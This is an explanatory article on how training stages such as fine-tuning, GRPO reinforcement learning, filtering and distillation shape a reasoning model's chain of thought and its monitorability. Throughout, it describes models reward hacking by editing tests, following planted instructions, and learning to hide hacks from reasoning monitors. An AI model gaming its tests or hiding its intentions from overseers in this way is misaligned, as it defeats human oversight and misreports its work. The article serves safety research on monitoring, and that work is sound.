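# Which training stages put optimisation pressure on a model's chain of thought

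## Why it matters whether a model's reasoning has been trained on

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes before it delivers an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this. If asked about the roots of an equation, it may write several thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of trial algebra, corrections and checks before giving a number. The model's output is what it delivers after the CoT or between stretches of it, such as the number, a piece of code, or a call to a search engine or other tool.

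People who oversee a model read its chain of thought, or have a second model read it, because it often shows things that the output does not. Some models have written in their reasoning that they were exploiting a flaw in a test or obeying an instruction planted on a web page. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes phrases such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". How much overseers can trust what they read depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model, and in particular on whether training rewarded the reasoning text for how it looked.

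### The stages of post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it teaches the model to answer questions, reason at length and use tools.

Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies example responses and trains the model to imitate them by making their exact tokens more probable. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning and the output, is called an episode. A grader scores the episode, and the score feeds into the reward, the number that training pushes upward. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in high-reward episodes and less likely to write what it wrote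 in the others. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with an answer key, a reward model (a network trained to predict which response people would prefer), or an ordinary language model with a marking scheme in its prompt.

The usual stages are these:

1. Cold start: the developer fine-tunes the model on example reasoning, so that it already writes in a suitable form when reinforcement learning begins.
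2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and similar fields, and a program checks its answers.
3. Preference and safety training: graders that stand in for human judgement score open-ended responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.
4. Distillation: a student model learns to reproduce the text, or the token probabilities, of one or more teacher models, reasoning included.

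*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model that made this kind of training famous, and the training stages it reports set the pattern. The developer fine-tuned the model on thousands of example conversations and then ran reinforcement learning. It sampled responses from the resulting model, fine-tuned again on a selection of them, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also distilled the finished model into smaller ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same stages in the reports on the Qwen3 models and remarks that frontier training repeats them, since each round of reinforcement learning supplies material for the next round of fine-tuning.

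Recipes from 2026 depart from the pattern in several ways. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an Amazon pipeline with eight sequential stages: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally human preferences. They order the stages mainly by how easily a model could game the grader, and leave the preference reward until last because it carries the greatest risk. Their fine-tuning stage uses nine million examples, and they stress that it builds capability and is not just a warm-up.

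Distillation has moved into the middle of the training process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each produced by its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them, a method known as on-policy distillation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) merges two such experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment, while *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts distillation before reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how the stages interact, and what order to put them in, as poorly understood. Readers therefore cannot infer what happened to a model's reasoning from a standard recipe and have to check that model's own training stages.

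### Reasoning that is incomplete and still useful

Faithfulness and monitorability are two properties of reasoning text that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far the text reflects the computation that produced the output. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability in nearly these terms, and the properties it covers include misbehaviour, such as deception, and harmless facts, such as whether the model relied on a hint.

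*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a toy example of reasoning that is unfaithful but still informative. A model works on a hard problem, and its prompt also contains a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem. It then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, which gives 16, returns to the problem for a while, adds 7 to the 16, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, so its reasoning is not faithful in the strict sense. But a reader can still see that the 23 came from arithmetic unrelated to the problem, which is the important part for an overseer.

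METR ran this experiment on Claude and Qwen models from 2025. It gave a detector (OpenAI's o3 model) the problem, the reasoning and the output, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the cases of clue use and 96.2% of the genuine solutions. The detection rate stayed near 99% even for clues so simple that the model could use them without writing anything down. Presumably a correct answer to a very hard problem stands out when no derivation leads up to it. If so, the result should carry over less well to tasks where a plausible justification is easy to make up.

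Much of the pessimism about reasoning text comes from a stricter test, based only on whether the text mentions the hint. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test equates silence with unfaithfulness and assumes that a model's internal computation can be neatly written out as a series of steps. The objection seems right about faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who needed to know about the hint itself.

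### Why the text counts as evidence

The case for using reasoning text to learn how a model reasons assumes that the model needs the text for hard tasks and that nobody has selected the text for how it looks. Korbak and colleagues published the first joint statement of this case in July 2025. About forty people signed the paper, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, though they wrote as individuals rather than for their employers.

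Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it in again. So a calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must at some point pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

Needing to use the chain of thought as working memory would not alone make the text legible, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. According to the paper, pretraining on human writing leaves a strong habit of using words as people use them. The paper calls the combination the externalised reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. Because the habit comes from training, further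 training can erode it.

The other condition is that the reward depends only on the result. Suppose a model has to make a failing program pass its tests, and it does so by editing the tests. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, writing "it would be easier to change the test" in the reasoning does not lower the model's reward. Training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to the result. Korbak and colleagues compare such reasoning to a network's activations, the internal numbers that nobody supervises directly, and conclude that it may contain things that would be penalised in an output, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI describes the chain of thought under such training as a private space. In the older practice of asking a chat model to "think step by step", the reasoning was not private in this sense, because it was part of the reply, and developers had trained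 those models to make their replies look helpful and harmless.

If the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it finds the sentence about changing the test, the model can regain the reward in two ways. It can stop editing tests, or it can keep editing them and stop writing the sentence. If nothing else catches the edit, both earn the same score, so the reward doesn't favour the first. The second is called obfuscation, which means that the behaviour continues but the reasoning text no longer reveals it.

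A clean chain of thought is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a misbehaving model is less likely to write one than a well-behaved model. Training that selects reasoning for its appearance makes a misbehaving model more likely to write a clean chain of thought. If the two become equally likely to write one, an overseer learns nothing about the model's behaviour from seeing it.

Training can also put pressure on the reasoning when no grader reads it. Even if a preference model scores only the output, the same weights write both the output and the reasoning, so changing one may alter the other. Whether a given model meets the second condition therefore depends on its training pipeline, and the answer is often mixed. DeepSeek-R1's first experiments put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, but a safety grader used later evaluated the reasoning together with the answer.

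Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training on reasoning. They write that grading the steps might make a model reason in safer ways and might allow supervision of tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. A developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. Some rewards on reasoning text may even improve monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report this result in three test models after a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The argument against training on reasoning therefore applies specifically to rewards that a model can earn by making its reasoning look good.

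It also leaves open how well a monitor will use what it reads. Exame reports that in a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it had only the record of actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning.

### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it tends to write

A model may write its reasoning down because it cannot do the task otherwise, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, or because it has the habit, which they call propensity. A long proof is an example of necessity. If a model remarks "the user seems to want me to agree" before agreeing, that is propensity, since it could agree just as well without the remark.

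For each clue in its experiment, METR estimated the probability that a model would assign to the clue's solution without writing anything first. It called a clue trivial if that probability was at least 99%, and said a clue required a chain of thought if it was at most 1%. In 21,272 episodes with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Models often didn't mention trivial clues.

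The hints that METR reused from Anthropic's earlier tests were all trivial for every model METR tried, which partly explains why models mentioned them at low rates in those tests. This may also help explain a more worrying result. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic's summary of its study, reports that models that learnt to exploit flawed rewards in training almost never said so in their reasoning. If an exploit takes no working out, a model can leave it out of its reasoning and still use it just as well.

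Training pressure can remove reasoning that a model writes out by propensity more easily than reasoning it writes out by necessity. If the model can reach the answer without a sentence, even a slight penalty on that sentence, or on length in general, can remove it. If the sentence holds an intermediate result, a model that drops it loses the answer and the reward. Pressure can still change the form of necessary reasoning, into vaguer wording or something close to a code, but the model then has to learn to work in that form. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat monitoring that relies on propensity as a bonus. It can catch some misbehaviour, but finding nothing is not strong evidence of safety. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need hard reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

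Necessity has its own weaknesses, which work from late 2026 has made clearer. One is that models' need for written reasoning shrinks. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without it when they have a stronger base model or certain changes of architecture. It also finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning text when instructed to. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

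The other weakness is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to do a task, but not need to write down what an overseer wants to know. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on thyroid diagnosis with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning. Then they deleted one fact about the patient from the prompt and measured how much the success rate fell. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts with the fact and in 40 without it, at least 10 of the 50 successes, or 20%, depended on the fact. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never gave either as a factor.

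Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the simple division with four levels:

- Level 0: the model may not need the reasoning at all.
- Level 1: it needs the reasoning to reach the answer.
- Level 2: it needs the reasoning to process the particular property that the monitor is looking for.
- Level 3: that property takes up a run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to it.

They found failures at the first three levels. To test for level 2, they inserted the patient's sex only after the reasoning had settled on an answer, which reproduced about 7% of the total effect of sex. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which shifted slightly without mentioning sex. METR's harder clues probably belong at level 3 because the model had to work them out, which would reconcile the two results. The tasks here were benign and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so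 the finding provides little direct evidence about a frontier model that plans sabotage.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 once the run of steps is long enough, except for models that have strong controllability or illegible reasoning, or whose training put direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

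## How a training signal reaches the reasoning tokens

Reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning even when the grader scores only the answer, because the reward applies to the whole attempt. Training therefore nearly always affects a reasoning model's chain of thought, so the more useful question is which text the reward depended on.

### One reward for every token

Write an episode as a prompt x, the reasoning z and the output o. In the vocabulary of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, which is teaching material on learning from human feedback, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes at the end. Let π(z, o | x) be the probability that the model writes this reasoning and this output after this prompt, and let R be the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward J, a weighted sum over everything the model might write:

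```
J = Σ π(z, o | x) · R
```

A small change to the model's weights alters how probable each attempt is, but not the reward that the attempt earns. The gradient ∇J (the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest) therefore involves only the gradient of π. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the result is again an average over attempts, written E:

```
∇J = E[ R · ∇log π(z, o | x) ]
```

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradient then splits into two terms:

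```
∇J = E[ R · ∇log π(z | x)  +  R · ∇log π(o | x, z) ]
```

The first term changes the reasoning and the second changes the output. R multiplies both, even if the grader computed it from the output alone. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces any reasoning that yields a correct answer. That includes reasoning with lucky mistakes and reasoning about how to cheat.

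Only the grader's score enters the formula. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies the method to turning music notation into programs, notes that the grader need not be differentiable. Whether the grader is a unit test, a human rater or a monitor that reads the reasoning, the training signal is a single number that doesn't show which part of the text led to the score.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the raw reward with a comparison. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and attempt i receives the advantage

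```
A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r
```

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. An attempt that scores above the group's average gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable. One that scores below it becomes less probable. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes the advantage as "broadcast to all tokens", so a token in the middle of the reasoning gets the same A_i as the last token of the answer.

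The full algorithm has other parts that don't change this. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and clips the ratio to limit the size of each update. Many recipes also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The original version divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in a long failed attempt is pushed down less than each token in a short one. This can affect how long the reasoning grows even if no grader looks at it.

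Some training gives a reward for each step of the reasoning. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) derives the gradient for this case, in which each token's weight is the sum of the rewards from its position onward. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the rewards and then applies the same rule in a variant where a second model scores every step. A reward on one reasoning step therefore counts for that step and the text before it, but not for what follows, while a reward at the end counts for everything before it.

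### Four attempts at the same task

The model in the earlier example has to make a failing program pass its tests, and it can edit the tests instead of the program. It makes four attempts. In the first, it states in its reasoning that it will change the tests, and does so. In the second, it changes the tests without mentioning this in its reasoning. In the other two, it honestly tries to repair the program and fails. The table gives each attempt's reward and, after the arrow, its advantage. The penalty applies only when the model states in its reasoning that it will change the tests.

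| Attempt | Output-only reward | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hack, tests pass | 1 → +1.00 | 0.5 → +0.30 | 0 → −0.58 |
| Unstated hack, tests pass | 1 → +1.00 | 1 → +1.51 | 1 → +1.73 |
| Honest failure | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.90 | 0 → −0.58 |
| Honest failure | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.90 | 0 → −0.58 |

These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less than that number, as some software does, shrinks every advantage here by about 13% without changing its sign.

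With the output-only reward, training makes both hacks more likely and both honest attempts less likely. The sentence in which the model announces the edit gets the same +1 as the rest of its attempt, so the model learns to cheat but not to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model in a similar situation. It cheated more and more, and by the middle of training a monitor that read only its reasoning caught almost every case.

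With a penalty of 0.5, the stated hack still earns more than the group's average reward, so training still reinforces it. Training reinforces the unstated hack five times as strongly. Cheating therefore continues to spread, and a growing share of it is unstated, which a developer who watched only the monitor's alarms might mistake for progress.

With a penalty of 1, the stated hack scores no better than an honest failure, and training reinforces only the unstated hack. The tokens that edit the tests appear in both hacks, so they get +1.73 once and −0.58 once, or about +1.15 in total. This sum is rough because the two edits follow different text. The announcement appears only in the stated hack and gets −0.58. The model learns to keep editing the tests but stop announcing it. In this group, training starts to discourage the stated hack once the penalty exceeds two thirds, but any penalty favours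 the unstated hack over the stated one.

Baker and colleagues used a reward of the last kind, which required an attempt to pass the tests without setting off a monitor of the reasoning. The resulting model still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor almost never detected it.

A penalty on a single reasoning step would target the words even more narrowly. Under the rule for step rewards, it lowers the weight of the announcement and the text before it, but barely affects the edit that follows.

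The example has no honest success, but adding one would not solve the problem. If one of the failures becomes a genuine repair, the penalty of 1 gives rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. The unstated hack and the genuine repair receive the same advantage, so which of them spreads will depend largely on how often the model already produces each. Where editing a test is easier than repairing a program, the hack starts out more common.

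The penalty also can't reinforce something the model never writes. If both hacks in the group are stated, a penalty of 1 gives four rewards of zero, so every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a run with the same lack of signal, where the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt failed. With a penalty of 0.5, two stated hacks earn 0.5 each, and normalisation returns their advantages to +1, the same as with no penalty. With either penalty, the pressure towards concealment begins only when the model happens to leave out the sentence that states the hack. Large groups make such an omission more likely, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question.

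### When a grader's access to the reasoning matters

Reasoning can be exposed to a grader that puts no direct pressure on it. Suppose a program receives the complete text of an episode but extracts only the final number and compares it with an answer key. Any other reasoning followed by the same number would get the same score, so the grader rewards one way of writing over another only through its effect on the answer.

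A grader's access to the reasoning creates pressure only if the score varies with the reasoning while the prompt and output stay fixed. If the reward R(z, o) is the same for every reasoning trace z, it depends only on the output o. This is harder to check for a language model grader than for a program, because the model may give a higher mark when the reasoning looks careful, even if it is instructed to judge only the answer. Such an instruction is some evidence that there was no pressure, but a developer could get better evidence by swapping the reasoning and scoring the same answer again.

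Under GRPO, the score must also vary within the group to affect training. If a grader takes 0.5 off all four attempts for the same fault in their reasoning, the average falls by 0.5 too and the advantages don't change. The penalty has no effect until some attempts avoid the fault.

The same normalisation can give a very small preference a large effect. Suppose all four attempts solve the task honestly and the grader takes 0.01 off one of them because its reasoning is untidy. The rewards are 0.99, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages are −1.73 for the untidy attempt and +0.58 for each of the others, exactly as they would be if the deduction were 1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty and keeps only the ranking. A style term described as having "a small weight" can therefore still have a large effect, unless the recipe leaves out the division or skips groups whose attempts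 all got the same result on the task.

Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are common. Verma explains that when the reward is either 0 or 1, the model learns from a group only if some attempts are right and others are wrong. As the model improves, more prompts produce groups in which every attempt is right, while the hardest prompts still produce groups in which every attempt is wrong. In one run on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, 70% of the steps showed zero reward because every attempt was wrong. Verma's run had no other reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. In a recipe with an extra score for length or style, that score alone would decide which attempts to reinforce in such groups.

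Exposure can also happen earlier in the pipeline. Korbak and colleagues describe a case in which people see the reasoning while they rate responses, and a developer trains a reward model on their ratings. The reward model later scores outputs without the reasoning, but it may have learned preferences that the reasoning influenced. According to Baker and colleagues, a summary of the reasoning can have the same effect if it sways users who are choosing between two responses.

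### What loss masking does and doesn't do

Episodes with tools contain text that the model didn't write, such as search results. If the algorithm treats these tokens like the others, a successful attempt will make them more probable too, which trains the model to imitate a search engine. Developers prevent this with a loss mask, a sequence of ones and zeros that multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient.

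*PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, sets the mask to 1 for tokens the model generated, including its reasoning and search queries, and to 0 for retrieved text. The zeros remove the retrieved tokens from the update, but the model still reads them as context. In *Search-R1* (2025), an earlier search-agent method, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained more stably and performed better with the mask than without it.

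A mask determines which tokens the gradient acts on without changing the grader's input. Hiding text from the grader changes only that input. In ordinary output-only training, the developer hides the reasoning from the grader but doesn't mask it, so the reasoning tokens still receive the full advantage of their attempt.

A developer could also mask the reasoning tokens out of the loss while still letting the grader read them. In the four-attempt example with a penalty of 1, the −0.58 would apply only to the edit that followed the announcement, and the +1.73 only to the edit made without one. The model would learn to avoid the hack after announcing it and to keep using it when it hadn't announced it. No term in the gradient would push directly against the announcement, but the update could still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the edits.

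Bakker and Anwar use masks so that the gradient from their reward for informative reasoning acts only on the reasoning tokens. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, and the gradient from this penalty acts only on the output tokens. The penalty discourages the model from earning the reward by giving its words private meanings.

The statement "we mask tool responses from the loss" doesn't show what the grader saw. "We strip the thinking before scoring" means that the grader didn't see the thinking, but training may still have changed it. "Masked reasoning" could mean that the reasoning was left out of the loss or that it was hidden from the grader, and only the surrounding text can show which. A healthy training curve doesn't show that the mask was right, either. Verma warns that in supervised fine-tuning, the loss can fall under a wrong mask while the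 model learns nothing useful.

### Classifying the pressure in a training stage

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have similar formulas. *DeepSeekMath* writes both as a gradient that makes some text more or less probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In fine-tuning on examples, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. When a developer samples responses and fine-tunes on only the correct ones, the text comes from the model, and the coefficient is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. In GRPO, the coefficient depends on the advantage.

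A training stage can put pressure on reasoning text in the five ways below, and one stage may combine several of them.

| Source of pressure | Direct? | What it selects for | Signs in a training description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss on reasoning | Yes | Resemblance to the example reasoning, including what it leaves out | Cold start; distillation; fine-tuning on "traces" or "full responses" |
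| Grader that reads the reasoning | Yes, if the score varies with it | Reasoning that the grader likes | Scores for the "whole response" or "trajectory"; step-by-step rewards; a monitor in the reward |
| Rule on form, language or length | Yes | Correct tags, a single language, brevity | "Format reward"; "language consistency"; "length penalty"; token budgets |
| Output-only reward | No | Reasoning that leads to high-scoring outputs | Exact match; unit tests; a reward model that receives only the final answer |
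| Selection of data or runs | Depends on what the selector reads | Traits shared by whatever survives | "Rejection sampling"; filtering; choice of checkpoints; repairs to tasks between runs |

An imitation loss puts direct pressure on the reasoning even if nobody judged it, because the loss is summed over the reasoning tokens themselves. If the examples never mention a hint that influenced the answer, the model learns to omit such hints too. The penalty for drifting from a reference model is also direct. In GRPO it applies to every output token, including the reasoning, and favours reasoning that the reference model would have written. This can preserve an open style or a guarded one, depending on how the reference model reasons.

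A direct reward depends on the reasoning text but need not favour innocent wording. *Native Reasoning Models* bases the reward for a piece of reasoning on how probable the correct answer becomes after it. Bakker and Anwar's reward compares the probability of an output after its own reasoning with its average probability after each piece of reasoning in the group.

Direct rewards can also lead to poor reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* compares its rewards with RLPR, an earlier reward that averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, RLPR led to short, repetitive reasoning. Easy tokens probably dominated the average, so the model could score well without working out the hard ones. Those of the paper's own rewards that gave more weight to hard tokens avoided this problem. It therefore helps to check, for each direct reward, the easiest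 way a model could earn it.

Rules on form vary widely in how much of the reasoning they affect. *Native Reasoning Models* also has a format loss, which applies only to the two special tokens that open and close the reasoning and doesn't constrain the content between them. A length penalty affects all of that content. Baker and colleagues worry that such a penalty could lead a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations, where a monitor can't read it.

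Selection is the hardest stage to classify. A filter that keeps responses with correct answers, without checking the reasoning, puts only indirect pressure on the reasoning, although the fine-tuning that follows uses an imitation loss. If the filter also discards reasoning that looks untidy or unsafe, it is safer to treat the stage as direct, because fine-tuning will train the model to reproduce the kind of reasoning the filter keeps.

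Selection between runs is weaker and easier to miss. While training a frontier model, OpenAI's researchers used a monitor that read its reasoning to find flaws in the training tasks, then fixed them. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes only the hacks that show up in the reasoning, and later training could reinforce the rest. They had found no evidence of this effect when they wrote. Korbak and colleagues list it as indirect pressure.

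*DeepSeekMath* and many later papers use "output" for everything the model writes after the prompt, including the reasoning. In these papers, "the reward model scores each output" describes a grader that reads the reasoning, although it sounds as if the reward depends only on the final answer. Papers usually define the term next to the reward formula, and the formula is a better guide than the prose if it shows which text goes into the grader.

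## Stages that imitate reasoning: cold start, filtering and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning uses no reward, but it shapes the wording of a model's reasoning more directly than any other stage because it trains the model to reproduce the examples token by token. Reinforcement learning scores an attempt, and the model can use any wording that earns a high score.

### The loss on each reasoning token

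The quantity that fine-tuning pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it is

```
L = − Σ m_t · log π(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

where the sum runs over positions t, y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and m_t is the loss mask. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the example. *TUDUM* (2026), a pipeline that teaches the Qwen3.5-27B model to reason in Turkish, switches the mask on at the tag that opens the reasoning, so the loss covers the whole trace.

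Suppose the model repairing a failing program reaches a point in its reasoning where it would start a sentence about editing the tests with probability 0.3, go on examining the function with probability 0.6, and write something else with probability 0.1. The training example goes on examining the function. If we treat each continuation as a single token, the gradient raises the logit of the example's continuation in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the other two logits in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1. The sentence about editing the tests becomes less likely because the example doesn't contain it, not because anyone judged it.

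Over many examples, these pushes balance out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 5% of the examples mention the tests at such a point, a fully trained model will mention them about 5% of the time. How often a model mentions something therefore depends on who wrote the examples and which ones the developer kept.

### Cold start

The examples can differ greatly from what a model wrote while solving a problem. The *DeepSeek-R1* team built its cold-start data by sampling several attempts per prompt from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learnt to reason through reinforcement learning alone. They kept attempts with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote further examples to match, and people checked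 the results.

The team gives a commercial reason for this, saying that users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking in the first person. They also concede that the style may create unwarranted trust and mostly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers.

A rewritten trace is a second model's account of how an answer was reached, edited for readability. No model has ever used that text to work anything out, whereas a filter keeps traces that a model did use on the way to an answer. The student has to learn to reason in the rewritten style. DeepSeek went further in a later fine-tuning stage. For some tasks outside mathematics and coding, it prompted its chat model DeepSeek-V3 to produce a chain of thought before answering, with short paragraphs, a conversational tone and attention to the user's unstated needs.

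The cold start in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) stays closer to its source model, QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model that generated the candidate responses. The team first removed any question that an ordinary chat model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so that the new model wouldn't learn to rely on superficial guessing. This probably helps monitoring too, because the remaining examples are ones where reasoning helps produce the answer. The team also kept the number of examples and training steps small, to leave room for reinforcement learning to change the reasoning. Amazon's Rufus-Air team took the opposite view of this stage's purpose and used nine million fine-tuning examples.

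### How a filter becomes a selection pressure

In rejection sampling, a model makes many attempts and the developer fine-tunes it only on those that pass some test. If the test covers the reasoning as well as the output, it can select for concealment even when nobody intends that.

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 attempts at repairing failing programs. The first filter keeps every attempt that passes the tests. The second also selects on the reasoning. It discards 90% of the passing attempts that state a plan to edit the tests, and 10% of the other passing attempts because their reasoning is untidy.

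| Attempt | Sampled | Kept if tests pass | Kept if reasoning also looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Edits the tests and says so | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| Edits the tests silently | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Fails | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |

With the first filter, hacks make up 25% of the training data, and three quarters of them are stated. With the second, hacks fall to 10%, but only a quarter are stated, so silent hacks rise slightly, from 6.25% to 7.5% of the data. By using the second filter, the developer reduces cheating in the data but also teaches the model to hide most of what remains.

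The second filter does not reduce the share of silent hacks among the passes that look clean. Before filtering, 50 of these 650 passes were silent hacks, and afterwards 45 of 585 were, which is 7.7% both times. A program that checked whether the test files had changed would have removed all 200 hacks without reading any reasoning.

The damage can persist through later reinforcement learning. Training that checks only whether the tests pass reinforces stated and silent hacks equally, as in the four attempts of the earlier example. If hacking becomes common again during that training, the model starts out stating its hacks 25% of the time instead of 75%.

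All of this can happen without a rule against admissions, because a judge that gives higher scores to confident, focused reasoning will tend to mark down a trace that digresses into whether the tests could be changed.

### Filters in published recipes

Most of the filters that developers described in 2025 concern readability. For its second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek kept only correct responses and dropped chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the raw text was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 others. At the reported average length of 5,355 tokens, the full set contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

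None of these rules targets admissions, but the rule against code blocks may still filter out some of them, since a model that uses its reasoning to draft a change to a test would probably write the change as code.

DeepSeek's check for correct answers is harder to classify. Where simple rules couldn't settle a question, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. The example prompt defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". It is unclear from the description whether DeepSeek-V3 received the chain of thought or only the final solution. If it received the chain of thought, the check filtered responses by the content of their reasoning. Otherwise, "reasoning process" refers to the explanation that users see.

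*Qwen3 Technical Report* lists six reasons for removing a response from the cold-start data. Four are wrong answers, heavy repetition, inappropriate mixing of languages or styles, and suspected overlap with the validation questions. The other two are more relevant to an overseer.

One of these rules removes responses that clearly indicate guesswork. It removes a response that reads "I'll just pick B" but may keep one that picks B and makes up a justification. The rule makes sense for teaching a model to reason, but it also removes examples in which a model admits that it is guessing.

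The other filter removes responses whose reasoning and final summary disagree. Removing a response whose reasoning arrives at 12 and whose summary gives 15 should help a monitor. But the filter also removes responses in which the reasoning attributes the answer to a hint and the summary presents it as derived. The remaining responses mention the hint in both places or in neither, and which is more common will depend on the model that generated the data.

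Some reports from 2026 describe stricter selection. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering synthetic examples by the quality of both the reasoning and the final answer, and keeping only those that scored the maximum of 5 on all five dimensions. Under that rule, taking off a single point for an awkward remark is enough to exclude an example.

*TUDUM* gives counts for each step of filtering its mathematics data. Of 12,368 responses from a DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher, 10,876 had Turkish reasoning, 9,574 of those were correct, and 9,566 remained after the team removed duplicates. The language filter, which checks the reasoning text, therefore discarded more responses (1,492) than the correctness filter (1,302).

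Developers can also cut text from inside a trace. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One removes a step if it shares too many words with any of the five steps before it. Another uses a commercial language model to compress the reasoning while preserving its essential content. The paper's own method, which prioritises learning from segments of a trace, did better than all of them on the dataset tested.

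Those comparisons measure how well the trained model performs on tasks. The risk for an overseer is that a good compressor would remove remarks such as "the user seems to want me to agree", because they contribute nothing to the solution. Models write such remarks by habit, and fine-tuning on compressed traces would weaken the habit.

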